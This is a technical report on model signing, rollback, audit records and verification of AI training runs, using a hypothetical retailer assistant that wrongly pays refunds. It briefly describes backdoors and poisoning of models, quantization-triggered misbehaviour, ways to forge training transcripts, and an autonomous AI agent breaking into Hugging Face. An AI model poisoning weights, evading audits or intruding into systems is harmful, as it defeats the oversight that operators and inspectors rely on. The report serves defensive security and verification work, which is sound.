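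S3 also left notes about customers, and might have written "promised this customer a refund" about someone who never ordered anything. S4 reads the same notes, so it may pay these refunds even though it runs the old weights. Restoring the notes from 6 April would remove the false promises, but also four weeks of accurate information about complaints and deliveries. If each note includes the number of the snapshot that wrote it, the retailer can set aside S3's notes about refunds and keep the rest. The retailer has to start recording these numbers before anything goes wrong, because it can't add them reliably afterwards.

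The conversations could also cause harm later. The retailer made S3 by training on past conversations, and it will probably do so again. If the next training set includes conversations in which S3 refunded strangers, S5 could learn to do the same. The retailer should filter those conversations out by snapshot number too.

Copies of S3's weights may be running elsewhere. The retailer made a 4-bit copy for its shop tills, and it made a merged model by averaging S3's weights with those of its French model. A tombstone on version 3 doesn't cover either one, because each has its own digest and entry. The retailer has to find them through their lists of parents and bar them separately. It also has to send the tills a replacement. If the tills follow The Update Framework's rules, one that can't get the new list will still stop accepting the old one when it expires. The retailer can't recall a copy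 that somebody has already taken out of the company.

Other software may also have come to depend on S3's behavior. Suppose S3 began to give a reason code with each refund, and the accounts program now rejects refunds without one. S2's weights were not trained to give these codes, so every legitimate refund will fail after the rollback. The retailer would have to restore the older accounts program too, or add a small program that fills in the code. Burke and colleagues similarly note that in ordinary software, restoring one part without its matching configuration can break a release. The retailer should therefore test S4 as a whole, even though each part has run before.

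### Who may order a rollback

REBOUND enforces an operator's policy on who may order a rollback but doesn't suggest what that policy should be. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2026 security conference listed this as a concern.

The policy has to allow for emergencies. If the retailer needs three managers to approve any rollback, S3 may pay refunds all night before all three can be reached. But emergency changes still need a record of who approved them. OpenAI changed its prompt late on a Sunday night, and the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt two weeks later also happened at night. Without such a record, the two would look much alike to an auditor.

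One compromise is to approve a rollback in advance. When the retailer releases S3, the people who sign it could also sign a statement that any engineer on duty may return to S2 during the next 60 days. A thief with an engineer's password could then force a return to S2, but this would be little more than a nuisance because the approvers have already judged S2 acceptable. Going back further would need new approvals, since older versions are more likely to have known flaws. An engineer could also cut the refund limit to zero in seconds, before restoring anything, and this change should have its own record.

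Barring a version requires more caution than restoring one, because a malicious insider could bar every good version and leave the retailer with only the faulty one. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring two approvals out of three, or limiting how many versions anyone can bar in a given period. They describe no way to lift a tombstone, so a retailer that barred S2 by mistake would have to release it again as a new version.

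### Choosing a version to return to

When engineers call a version "last known good", they usually know only that nobody complained about it. If S2 handled 30,000 refund requests in its three weeks of operation without paying a false one, its true rate of false refunds is probably below 1 in 10,000. The usual rule, for 95% confidence, is to divide 3 by the number of trials. This assumes that someone would have noticed a false refund and that fraudsters were already trying to get one.

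S2's original tests can't settle the question either, because S3 passed the same tests. The retailer should test S2 on the conversations that S3 got wrong before going back to it. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-4o. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time before the April update, so the previous version might have had a milder form of the fault. OpenAI described that version's answers as "more balanced" and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

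An old version can also have good weights but insecure software. If the retailer had fixed a security hole in its server software in April, restoring everything from March would reopen it. The retailer would do better to run S2's weights on the repaired software and test the combination. Whoever bars an insecure version should record the reason, so that an engineer in a hurry doesn't treat the bar as a formality.

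### Permanent records and the duty to delete

Audit records must be protected from erasure, but privacy law often requires a company to erase personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for instance, gives people the right to have their data deleted in many circumstances. Suppose a customer asks the retailer on 1 June to delete everything it holds about her. Her notes are in the live database and probably in several stored snapshots.

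REBOUND lets the operator delete a version's files once the monitor has sealed a tombstone for it, while keeping the digest, the dates and the reasons. Burke and colleagues present this as a way to prove what an organisation deployed without having to store the files. An auditor can confirm that weights with the digest 5da3 ran in April, but can't find out what they would have done with a particular request.

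The retailer can delete the customer's notes without deleting whole snapshots. If it stores each customer's notes as a separate leaf of a Merkle tree, it can delete the contents of her leaf and keep the digest, and the root will still match the signed manifest. Short notes, like short configuration files, need a random value mixed in before hashing, and the retailer should delete that value too. Alternatively, it could encrypt each customer's notes with a separate key and destroy hers, which makes every stored copy of her notes unreadable at once, provided no backup of the key survives.

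Restoring an old snapshot can undo a deletion. If the retailer restores a database export from May, the customer's deleted notes will return. The retailer therefore needs a list of deletions that is never rolled back, and must reapply the whole list after every restoration. The list can use random customer numbers so that it doesn't become another store of personal data. The audit log needs similar care, because any customer's name typed into the "reason" field enters a record designed to be permanent.

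S3's weights are a harder case, because the retailer trained them on customers' conversations and a model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data. A privacy officer might want them deleted right away. The auditor needs them to find out why S3 paid the refunds, and a retailer with something to hide might welcome a lawful reason to destroy them. A tombstone lets the retailer stop using S3 immediately and delete the weights later. The retailer could move them to storage that only the investigators can open, record who holds them and set a date to delete them. After that date, anyone who finds a stray copy of S3 can still identify it by its digest, but if no copy remains, nobody can test S3 again.

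## How the design compares with model signing in use today

The retailer can build its snapshot system on OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that OpenSSF formalised in June 2025. OMS signs a model's files and can use a key held in an HSM, but it does not record which version came before, what a server has loaded or who approved a rollback.

### What an OpenSSF signature contains

An OMS signature is a separate file that the publisher stores beside the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes four layers, from the inside out:

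1. **File manifest.** The software hashes every file in the model's directory and lists each file's path with its digest.
2. **In-toto statement.** The listed files become the subjects of an in-toto statement, the format behind S3's provenance record.
3. **Signed envelope.** A format called the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) puts the statement and its signature in one file, so nobody has to keep two files together.
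4. **Sigstore bundle.** The outer layer adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

For S1, signed with the retailer's HSM, the result would look roughly like this:

```
model.sig
  Sigstore bundle
    verification material    the retailer's certificate chain
    DSSE envelope
      signature              made by the retailer's HSM
      in-toto statement
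        config.json          a94b...
        tokenizer.json       03fd...
        140 weight files     one digest each
```

To verify S1, a program hashes the files again, compares the digests with the list and checks the signature. Red Hat demonstrates this on Granite 3.2, a small IBM model. The signed model passes, but it fails after someone deletes its configuration file, even though the weights haven't changed.

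Signing the whole directory leaves no unsigned files for attackers to exploit. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tests an attack on deployments that sign only some files, such as the weights. The attacker works through the unsigned templates that wrap a user's request. Signing the entire release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper says open model hubs rarely do this.

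The signer can use a bare key pair, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a public or company authority, a PKCS #11 device such as an HSM, or a Sigstore identity. The file format is the same for every option, so one tool can verify all the signatures.

OMS signs files, so it doesn't cover the retailer's sampling temperature, refund limit or routing rules. The retailer could save the whole S1 manifest as a text file in the model's directory before signing, and include the digest of the previous record too. OMS could then detect later changes to the settings. But the standard verifier would treat the manifest as ordinary text, so it wouldn't check that the refund limit was €50 or that the previous record existed.

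The format was also meant to carry information about training. Red Hat wrote in April 2025 that a manifest could embed any metadata, including details of datasets and hardware. Two months later, Maruseac and colleagues wrote that support for such custom fields was still to come. OpenSSF hoped to add fields including training data sources, model version and hardware with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. The signing software has since reached at least version 1.1.1, though this is not the specification's version number. In July 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* still described OMS as a signature over the digests of a model's files.

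### Signing with a login

Sigstore calls its own method "keyless" signing. There is a key, but the signer uses it once and throws it away. If the retailer's release program signed S3 this way, it would go through these steps:

1. The program logs in to an identity provider, such as GitHub, and receives a token that names its account.
2. It creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
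3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
4. The program signs the manifest and deletes the private key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and puts the log's proof of inclusion in the bundle.

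A verifier states which account and identity provider it expects, then checks the certificate, the signature and the log entry. The check still works long after the certificate expires, because the verifier only needs evidence that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

The verifier must know the right account in advance, just as it would need to know the right public key, so the retailer has to give its auditor the account name through a channel that an attacker is unlikely to control.

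### A login or an HSM

Sigstore recommends keyless signing as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. The main advantage is that there is no key to steal between releases. In 2023, hackers used a Microsoft key that dated from 2016, and keyless signing would leave no such long-lived key. The public log also makes it hard for a rogue employee to release a model in the company's name unnoticed, as long as someone at the company reads the log.

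With keyless signing, anyone who takes over the retailer's release account can get a genuine certificate from Fulcio in seconds. The auditor must also rely on the identity provider, Fulcio and Rekor, none of which the retailer controls. An HSM can require approval from three out of five people and can work without an internet connection.

Some companies won't want their release dates in a public log. OMS lets a company run a private copy of Sigstore, but the company then controls both the certificate authority and the log, so an auditor who distrusts the company gains very little.

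In the standard tool, only signatures made with a Sigstore identity come with a log entry and timestamp. Red Hat explains that when signers use their own key, as they do with an HSM, the bundle contains only the public key or the certificate chain. A retailer that picks the HSM option gets a well-protected key but no independent evidence of when it signed, so it has to request a timestamp and make a log entry separately.

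The extra work is worthwhile for snapshots that an auditor may check in 2046. An HSM signature with a separate timestamp and a witnessed log entry gives the auditor most of the benefits of both methods. Keyless signing is probably safer for a student who shares a model from a laptop, since the student would probably otherwise keep the key in a file on the same laptop.

### Who signs and who checks

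NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company says that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it calls NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. Signed models have a badge on their web page. To check a model, a customer downloads it along with its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs the OpenSSF tool.

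One of the badges is on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published those files. To check whether they are the files Meta released, a customer needs a digest or signature from Meta. NVIDIA also tells customers to fetch the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service might replace both, so a careful customer would keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier visit or confirm it some other way.

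Kaggle and Hugging Face, two large public hubs, were behind NVIDIA in adopting model signing when the signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that nothing on these hubs indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its developer had trained. Sigstore designed the software so that hubs could verify signatures on upload or sign unsigned models themselves, but neither announcement named a hub that did so. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, reported later in 2025 that Google, which owns Kaggle, was working on a prototype.

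*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists Hugging Face's checks for malware, leaked passwords and unsafe "pickle" files, a Python format that can run code when opened. Two outside companies provide further scans. None of these scans would reveal that someone had swapped one harmless-looking set of weights for another.

Companies that run models in large data centres often treat them like other software packages. They store software in container registries, which identify each package by its digest. ModelPack, a specification from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025), lets them package models the same way. Its July 2025 version treated the model's files as opaque blocks of data and included only part of the descriptive metadata.

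*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* finds real adoption of model signing among publishers, with NVIDIA as its example, but says that verification when a server downloads a model "remains manual". Red Hat ships a tool that automates this check for programs that an administrator has labelled. When a new copy of a labelled program starts on a cluster, the tool first runs a small verification program, and the main program starts only if the model passes. Because the main program reads the files after the check, anyone able to change them in between could still alter the model that it loads.

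Nobody seems to have published figures on how many public models are signed or how many users verify the signatures. NVIDIA's statement covers only its own catalogue, and download counts for the signing software would be a poor measure of how often people run it.

### When users run a different file from the signed one

Even if every developer signed its models, many users would still run files the signatures don't cover. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized copy, often made by a volunteer with no link to the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how many of these copies an outsider could rebuild from the published information and compare byte for byte with the original.

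A survey of the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a common format for quantized models, found 198 with usable files. None recorded everything the survey's check required. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were probably available, but all 198 lacked a record of the software build that did the quantizing. Nineteen model pages named the release of the quantizing program, but none named the compiler, the type of processor or the setting that controls how the processor rounds.

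The rounding setting can change a quantized model's stored bytes even when nobody has tampered with them. Some processors compute a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three-digit arithmetic, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 in one step. In two steps, the product rounds to 5.61 and the answer is 0.01. Quantizing involves choosing a scale for each small block of weights, and a difference like this can change which scale is chosen, and therefore which bytes are stored.

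Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They matched one using only the information on the model pages. When they added the rounding setting and the precision that the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, which the file records, they matched seven on an Intel-type processor and five on an ARM one. Turning off the one-step calculation made the two processors produce identical files for the file types where rounding had caused the difference. In a test on one small model, turning it off raised perplexity by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance.

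The calibration data was harder to reproduce. Quantizing programs can use a file of statistics that shows which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute one of these files from the same text, but none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet quantizing with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

The retailer made a 4-bit copy of S3's weights for its shop tills, but the copy's record lists only the parent and the word "quantized", which isn't enough for an auditor to rebuild it. The retailer should also record the release of the quantization program, the compiler and processor, the rounding setting and the precision of each part of the model. It should keep the calibration file too, and put the file's digest in the manifest.

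A rebuilt copy that matches exactly gives an auditor much stronger evidence than one that is only close, and with the right records an exact match is usually possible. Liu and Tsai estimate that small random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary rounding differences, and that a targeted edit can escape their statistical test altogether. The BadEngram backdoor changed 0.019% of a model's parameters.

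A quantized copy can be unsafe even if it exactly matches the one an auditor gets by repeating the conversion. Researchers have built weights that behave well at full precision but badly after quantizing.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It made a stronger claim about its own container images and software packages, which it said it had "verified" to be clean.

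The difference in wording matters to anyone who downloaded a model that week, because a finding of "no evidence of tampering" depends on how thoroughly Hugging Face searched and whether its logs were complete. If the model's publisher had signed it, a user could have checked the files without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

Hugging Face reported none of the following changes to public models, but they show how far a publisher's signature would have helped:

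| Possible action by an intruder | What a user checking the publisher's signature would find |
|---|---|
| Alter a model's weights | The check fails |
| Alter the weights and the digest shown on the hub | The check fails, because the digest in the signature no longer matches |
| Alter the weights and remove the signature | There is nothing to check, so the result depends on whether the user insists on a signature |
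| Put back an older signed version | The check passes |
| Copy private data or weights | The check passes, because nothing has changed |

These results assume that the publisher keeps its signing key off the hub's servers. If the hub instead signed models with a key its servers could use, an intruder on those servers might also be able to sign altered models.

Stolen upload credentials would have been less dangerous under the same condition. An intruder who has a publisher's Hugging Face password can upload a new version but can't sign it without the publisher's HSM or Sigstore login.

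Even without a signature, the retailer could have checked in July whether the hub was still serving the same base model files as in March. It had recorded the weights' digest, 7c1e, in S1's manifest in March, so it could have downloaded the model again and compared the digests. A match would not have shown that the files came from the developer.

### Git, C2PA and model registries

Other common tools already do parts of what the snapshot design does. Git, which most developers use to track source code, comes closest to a provenance chain because every saved change, or commit, includes the digest of the one before it. Developers usually store large weight files separately and put their SHA-256 digests in the commit. However, the person who makes a commit also sets its date, and someone with enough access can replace a whole branch with a rewritten one. Container registries have no such chain,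 and a label like "latest" can move from one package to another without any cryptographic trace.

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, began as a way to show where photographs and videos came from. A C2PA manifest contains statements about a file, a digest that ties the statements to the file, and a signature. It can also list "ingredients", the earlier files used to make this one. For a photograph, these might be two pictures that an editor combined. For S3's weights, they would be S1's weights and the customer conversations. The ingredient list makes C2PA a good format for recording ancestry, and Intel's Atlas prototype uses it for this purpose, but a manifest does not show which file a server later loads.

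Teams use model registries to track their models. In MLflow, a popular open-source registry, each model has numbered versions, and a team can give one of them an alias such as "live". An engineer can roll back in seconds by moving the alias from version 3 to version 2, and the servers load version 2 the next time they request "live". MLflow can also store the training settings and a list of the software the model needs. But an administrator who can edit the registry's database can also edit its history, and the auditor has no signature to check.

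The table compares these tools in their ordinary form, without the extra systems that a company could build around them.

| | Weights | Live configuration | Time | Link to predecessor | Hardware key | Proof of what is running | Authorized rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Yes | Only if saved to a file | With a Sigstore identity | No | Optional | No | No |
| Git or registry digests | Yes | Only if saved to a file | Set by the user or server | Git only | Optional, for signed commits or packages | No | Can restore old files, but needs separate approval rules |
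| C2PA manifests | Yes | Only as a signed statement or file | Optional trusted timestamp | Lists source files | Optional | No | No |
| Model registries such as MLflow | Yes | Whatever the team logs | Registry's own clock | Version numbers only | No | No | Easy to do, but the record is editable |
| Full snapshot design | Yes | Yes | Trusted timestamp and witnessed log | Yes | Yes | Attestation or a proof of each answer, with the limits of each | Yes, with a monitor like REBOUND |

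The retailer could close most of the gap with existing tools. It would save its configuration and the previous record's digest as files before signing, and add a separate timestamp and log entry. Showing what is running and controlling rollbacks are harder, because both require changes to the servers that run the model, not just more files in the release.

### What security guidance asks for

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts: Building towards tamper-proof ML metadata records* (2025), which the group's board approved on 29 September 2025, treats model signing as a starting point and calls it a foundational concept. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced the paper in November alongside guidance on responding to security incidents. Signing can also help with incident response. Sigstore says it wants metadata that both people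 and machines can read, so that software can do much of the work after a compromise.

RAND, a US research organisation, has focused on protecting model weights from attackers. Its report *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, sets out 262 security controls against organised criminals and insiders. The researchers adapted the controls from a general NIST catalogue to address 31 kinds of attack that they consider highly feasible. They think a company could put the controls in place within six to twelve months.

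RAND's summary does not count how many controls address theft and how many address tampering. Many basic measures reduce both risks, including keeping weights on secure servers and off employees' own devices, according to a separate RAND guide. Other measures help with only one. Limiting how much data can leave a data centre makes it harder to steal 140 GB of weights but does not stop someone from editing them in place. A signature makes such edits detectable but does not hinder theft, because stolen weights still pass verification.

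NIST is using the same catalogue to develop guidance that covers configuration settings as well as weights. This is closer to what a snapshot has to protect, since the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt showed that protecting the weights alone is not enough.

Large developers may not have reached the third of RAND's five security levels yet. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below it. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, says in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) that neither is "fully at Rand SL-3". The same article reports that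 Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers.

These reports are mainly about theft, but a sophisticated insider could also alter weights before the HSM signs them. This makes it more important to compare digests from separate machines.

### Whether anyone runs the full design

No AI developer is publicly known to run the full design. Some may do more internally than they disclose, since a company has little reason to publish the details of its signing system. The public evidence shows only separate parts. NVIDIA signs its releases, Red Hat sells a tool that checks them, and the systems for proving answers and controlling rollbacks are research prototypes.

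*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF in March by Raza Sharif of the security company CyberSecAI, may be the closest to a complete plan. Sharif claims that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data. He proposes five linked records, for the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment and each answer. Each record includes the digest of the one before it. A root key, held in an HSM for years, signs keys that last for months, and those sign the deployment records. The keys that sign answers last only days or weeks.

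His chain follows one model from its data to its answers. It would connect an answer from S3 to the conversations S3 learned from. But it has no link from S3 back to S2, so it wouldn't reveal a missing version. It also has no procedure for authorizing a rollback.

Some of the details would cause problems in an audit. For quantized copies, Sharif records a digest of the quantizing program and the size of the errors in each layer. Liu and Tsai object that the digest identifies the program but does not show an outsider how to rebuild it, and that a check on error sizes can miss a small targeted edit.

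The draft's rule for compromised keys is a bigger worry. If someone steals a key used to sign answers, the provider withdraws it and customers must reject everything signed with it, including answers from before the theft. A provider could then disown an embarrassing answer by reporting a theft, unless the rule made an exception for answers with trusted timestamps, which Sharif mentions as a defence against false dates.

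## Snapshots as evidence for regulators and treaty inspectors

The retailer's chain contains only the snapshots that the retailer chose to record. If the retailer ran a second assistant on a rented server and never recorded it, every signature, timestamp and witnessed checkpoint in the chain would still be valid. This is a bigger problem when a company or government has promised not to train a certain kind of model, because it would leave out any training run that broke the promise.

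An outside party needs some reason to think that nothing is missing from a developer's log. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the task as proving that a computing cluster ran no undeclared workloads. Even a carefully signed log can't prove this. The evidence has to come from something the developer can't train a model without, such as chips, electricity or network cables.

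### Snapshots taken by the chip

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that AI chips take the snapshots themselves. The scheme is meant for rules on very large training runs, whether a government imposes them on companies or countries agree them by treaty. It works like this:

1. **The chip takes a snapshot.** At a random moment, the chip's firmware briefly freezes its work and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage. The copy contains only that chip's share of the model. The moment has to be random, or the developer could swap in fake weights just before the copy.
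2. **The chip records a digest.** The firmware hashes the copy. It then either stores the digest in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to the inspectors' server, and resumes work only when the server confirms receipt.
3. **The developer keeps a training transcript.** This includes the settings and code, the training data in order, and weights saved along the way. The developer gives the inspectors digests of all this and keeps the originals.
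4. **Inspectors sample chips.** They pick chips at random from a directory of who owns each one. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored digests and look for signs of tampering.
5. **The developer explains each digest.** For every snapshot on a sampled chip, it must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The inspectors test whether the transcript is genuine and whether the training broke any rules.

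A developer that trains a forbidden model can leave it out of its own records, but the chips used for training will have recorded it. To hide the model, the developer would have to tamper with every chip involved, keep the chips out of the directory, or forge a transcript.

The scheme doesn't cover small training runs. The retailer fine-tuned S3 on 320,000 conversations, counting repeats. If each was 1,000 tokens long, the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, or a day and a half on one Nvidia H100 chip at full speed. No practical sampling scheme would find a run that small. Shavit accepts this limit, partly because policing small runs would mean watching people's personal computers.

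### How many chips to inspect

Equation 1 in Shavit's paper gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period. Here it is in two parts:

```
q  =  H / (a × T × C)  ×  (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

s  ≥  log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)  ×  T_m / T
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run |
| H | Size of the training run, in arithmetic operations (FLOP) |
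| a | Operations that one chip can perform per day |
| T | Length of the training run, in days |
| C | Total number of chips the developer owns |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day |
| T_m | Length of a monitoring period, in days |
| q | Probability that inspecting one random chip turns up evidence (a shorthand added here) |

The developer needs at least H/(aT) chips to finish on time, so dividing by C gives the chance that a random chip took part. The other factor in q is the chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot during the period. If each inspection succeeds with probability q, then n inspections all fail with probability (1 − q)^n, and taking logarithms gives the n that makes this small enough.

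Take a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP by a developer with 100,000 H100s. Shavit credits each chip with 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 per day. The run then takes about 114,600 chip-days, which is 314 chips working for a year (T = 365), or 0.314% of the developer's stock. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip averages three in a 30-day period and has a 95% chance of at least one (1 − e^−3). Multiplying the two gives q = 0.298%. For 90% detection, the inspectors need log(0.1)/log(1 − 0.00298), or about 771 inspections over the year. That is 64 chips every 30 days. (The caption of Shavit's table gives 30 days as T, but the table's figures match a T of 365 and a T_m of 30.)

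A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove that the run exceeded the threshold H, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice H. Inspectors who want to catch every run above 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP have to set H to half that figure, which doubles the number of inspections to about 1,540.

Developers of the newest models seldom publish how much computing they used. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest runs since then are probably bigger. A run the size of Grok 4's, spread over a year, needs about 15,900 H100s. If the developer owns 200,000, the run uses about one chip in thirteen, and 29 inspections a year are enough.

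International inspectors might have to treat the whole world as one developer, because a government could spread a run across several companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Counting each of them as an H100 gives these totals:

| Size of run | Chips in the pool | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 | 771 |
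| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 20.2 million | About 156,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 200,000 | 29 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 20.2 million | About 3,090 |

Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so four inspectors could check the samples in the last row. If the average chip were three times as fast as an H100, a run would need a third as many chips, and inspectors would have to check three times as many samples, or about 9,260. Checking the samples in the second row would take more than 150 inspectors even at H100 speed. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

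Changing the number of chips and the length of a training run does little to help a developer avoid detection. Shavit calculates that training on fewer chips for up to 100 times as long reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%, because each chip then goes through more rounds of sampling. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

### Chips that nobody has listed

All of this assumes that the inspectors know C. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in the same count could be traced to an owning company. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and the others belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even 200,000 unlisted chips would be twelve times as many as the Grok-sized run needs, and the inspectors could not sample any of them.

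Shavit would build the directory by tracking each chip from the factory to its owner. This is realistic for new chips because so few companies can make them. For chips already sold, inspectors would have to find the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably spot data centres above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) and may miss smaller ones. Training slowly would therefore help a cheat hide. Spread over two years, the Grok-sized run would need only about 7,900 chips, few enough to fit in a building that satellites might miss.

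### Proof-of-Learning: rerunning part of the training

Suppose the inspectors find a digest on a chip and the developer gives them a transcript that supposedly explains it. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Proof-of-Learning, which other researchers proposed in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model, offers a cheaper test. The developer saves the weights every k steps. The verifier picks a few of these saves, reruns the next k steps from each with the recorded data, and compares the result with the developer's next save:

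```
distance( W_(i+k), W'_(i+k) )  <  ε
```

W is the set of weights the developer saved, W' is the set from the verifier's rerun, and ε is the tolerance. For a model with just two weights, the developer might have saved (3.100, 3.900) and the rerun might give (3.101, 3.898). The distance between them is about 0.002, which passes if ε is 0.01.

The test needs a tolerance, ε, because rounding differences make two honest runs of the same training gradually diverge. Longer rerun segments need a larger ε.

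That tolerance also leaves room for cheating. Each rerun starts from the developer's own save, so a cheat could push the weights slightly off course in every segment and stay within ε each time. Over 1,000 segments, these shifts could add up to a thousand times the tolerance. Shavit reports that later papers found ways to forge transcripts that pass the original test. *OVIG* (2026) makes the same criticism of checks that reduce a whole interval to one distance. It also warns that bit-for-bit replay is hard to achieve with software optimised for fast training. Its newer method compares gradients, the directions in which each step moves the weights, and allows for the drift that hardware differences cause in honest training.

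### Proof-of-Training-Transcript: a harder problem

Proof-of-Learning was meant to stop a thief who has the finished model and the training data but doesn't know the order in which the data was used. A developer hiding a forbidden run also has the true training transcript, and may be willing to spend more on forging a false one than it spent on the training.

Shavit calls the test for this case Proof-of-Training-Transcript. The verifier's check must use at most J units of computing and nearly always pass an honest transcript. Nobody with less than F units should be able to make a substantially different transcript that reliably passes. A good method has a small J and an F so large that cheating isn't worth the money. Shavit did not have such a method and left finding one to later research.

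A developer could attempt two simple forgeries: claiming that a snapshot's weights were the random numbers training started from, or reporting one long run as twenty short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Inspectors can rule out both by requiring every run to start from weights that an agreed generator produces from a short seed. They can then regenerate those weights and compare them with the reported ones.

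Precommitment makes forgery even harder. Before training starts, the chip logs a digest of the settings and of the training data in order. The developer doesn't yet know what weights the training will produce or when the chip will copy them, so it can't prepare a false transcript that leads to the weights the chip copied. This method is hard to apply to reinforcement learning because the model generates much of its own training data during training, and the digest can't cover data that doesn't exist when the chip logs it.

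*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets two requirements for a training transcript. It must be faithful, meaning that running it gives the claimed results, and unique, meaning that nobody could practically have produced it without doing that training. Inspectors can test faithfulness by rerunning segments. To test uniqueness, they need to limit what counts as plausible training, for example by checking that the model improved with added computing at about the rate that models normally do.

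### What later work has achieved

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) may describe the most complete working system so far. Its software records every training step in a signed chain. Hashing all the weights at each step would be slow, so the software multiplies them by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the much smaller result. An edit that leaves this result unchanged has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch in other ways. The software also replays randomly chosen steps to check that the declared training procedure gives the recorded result.

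If an inspector replays 1% of the training steps and the developer can't predict which, a developer that falsifies 500 steps has less than a 1% chance of avoiding every replay (0.99^500). One that falsifies a single step has a 99% chance, so replays are better at catching extra training than one quick change.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. This is a large advance on proofs that rely on mathematics alone. Liu and Sharma cite one such proof that takes almost a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters.

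Their fast version relies on a program disguised so thoroughly that the developer supposedly can't copy or alter it. That may be good enough for its intended purpose of letting researchers trust each other's published results, but a government with skilled hackers would be much harder to defend against. The system also certifies only the run that the developer submits, so it needs Shavit's chip inspections, or something like them, to show that there was no other run.

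### How close the hardware is

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey released more widely in 2025, estimate how feasible each part is and how long its research and development would take:

| Part of the scheme | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's registry of training transcripts | High | Less than 1 year |
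| Random starting weights that inspectors can check | High | Less than 1 year |
| Proof-of-Training-Transcript | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Weight logging on the chip | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Partial reruns of training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that these are rough guesses. They add that it may be impossible to know that a given transcript is the only one that fits. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranked 20 mechanisms and still placed proof of training in the research and development stage, along with on-chip metering of computing.

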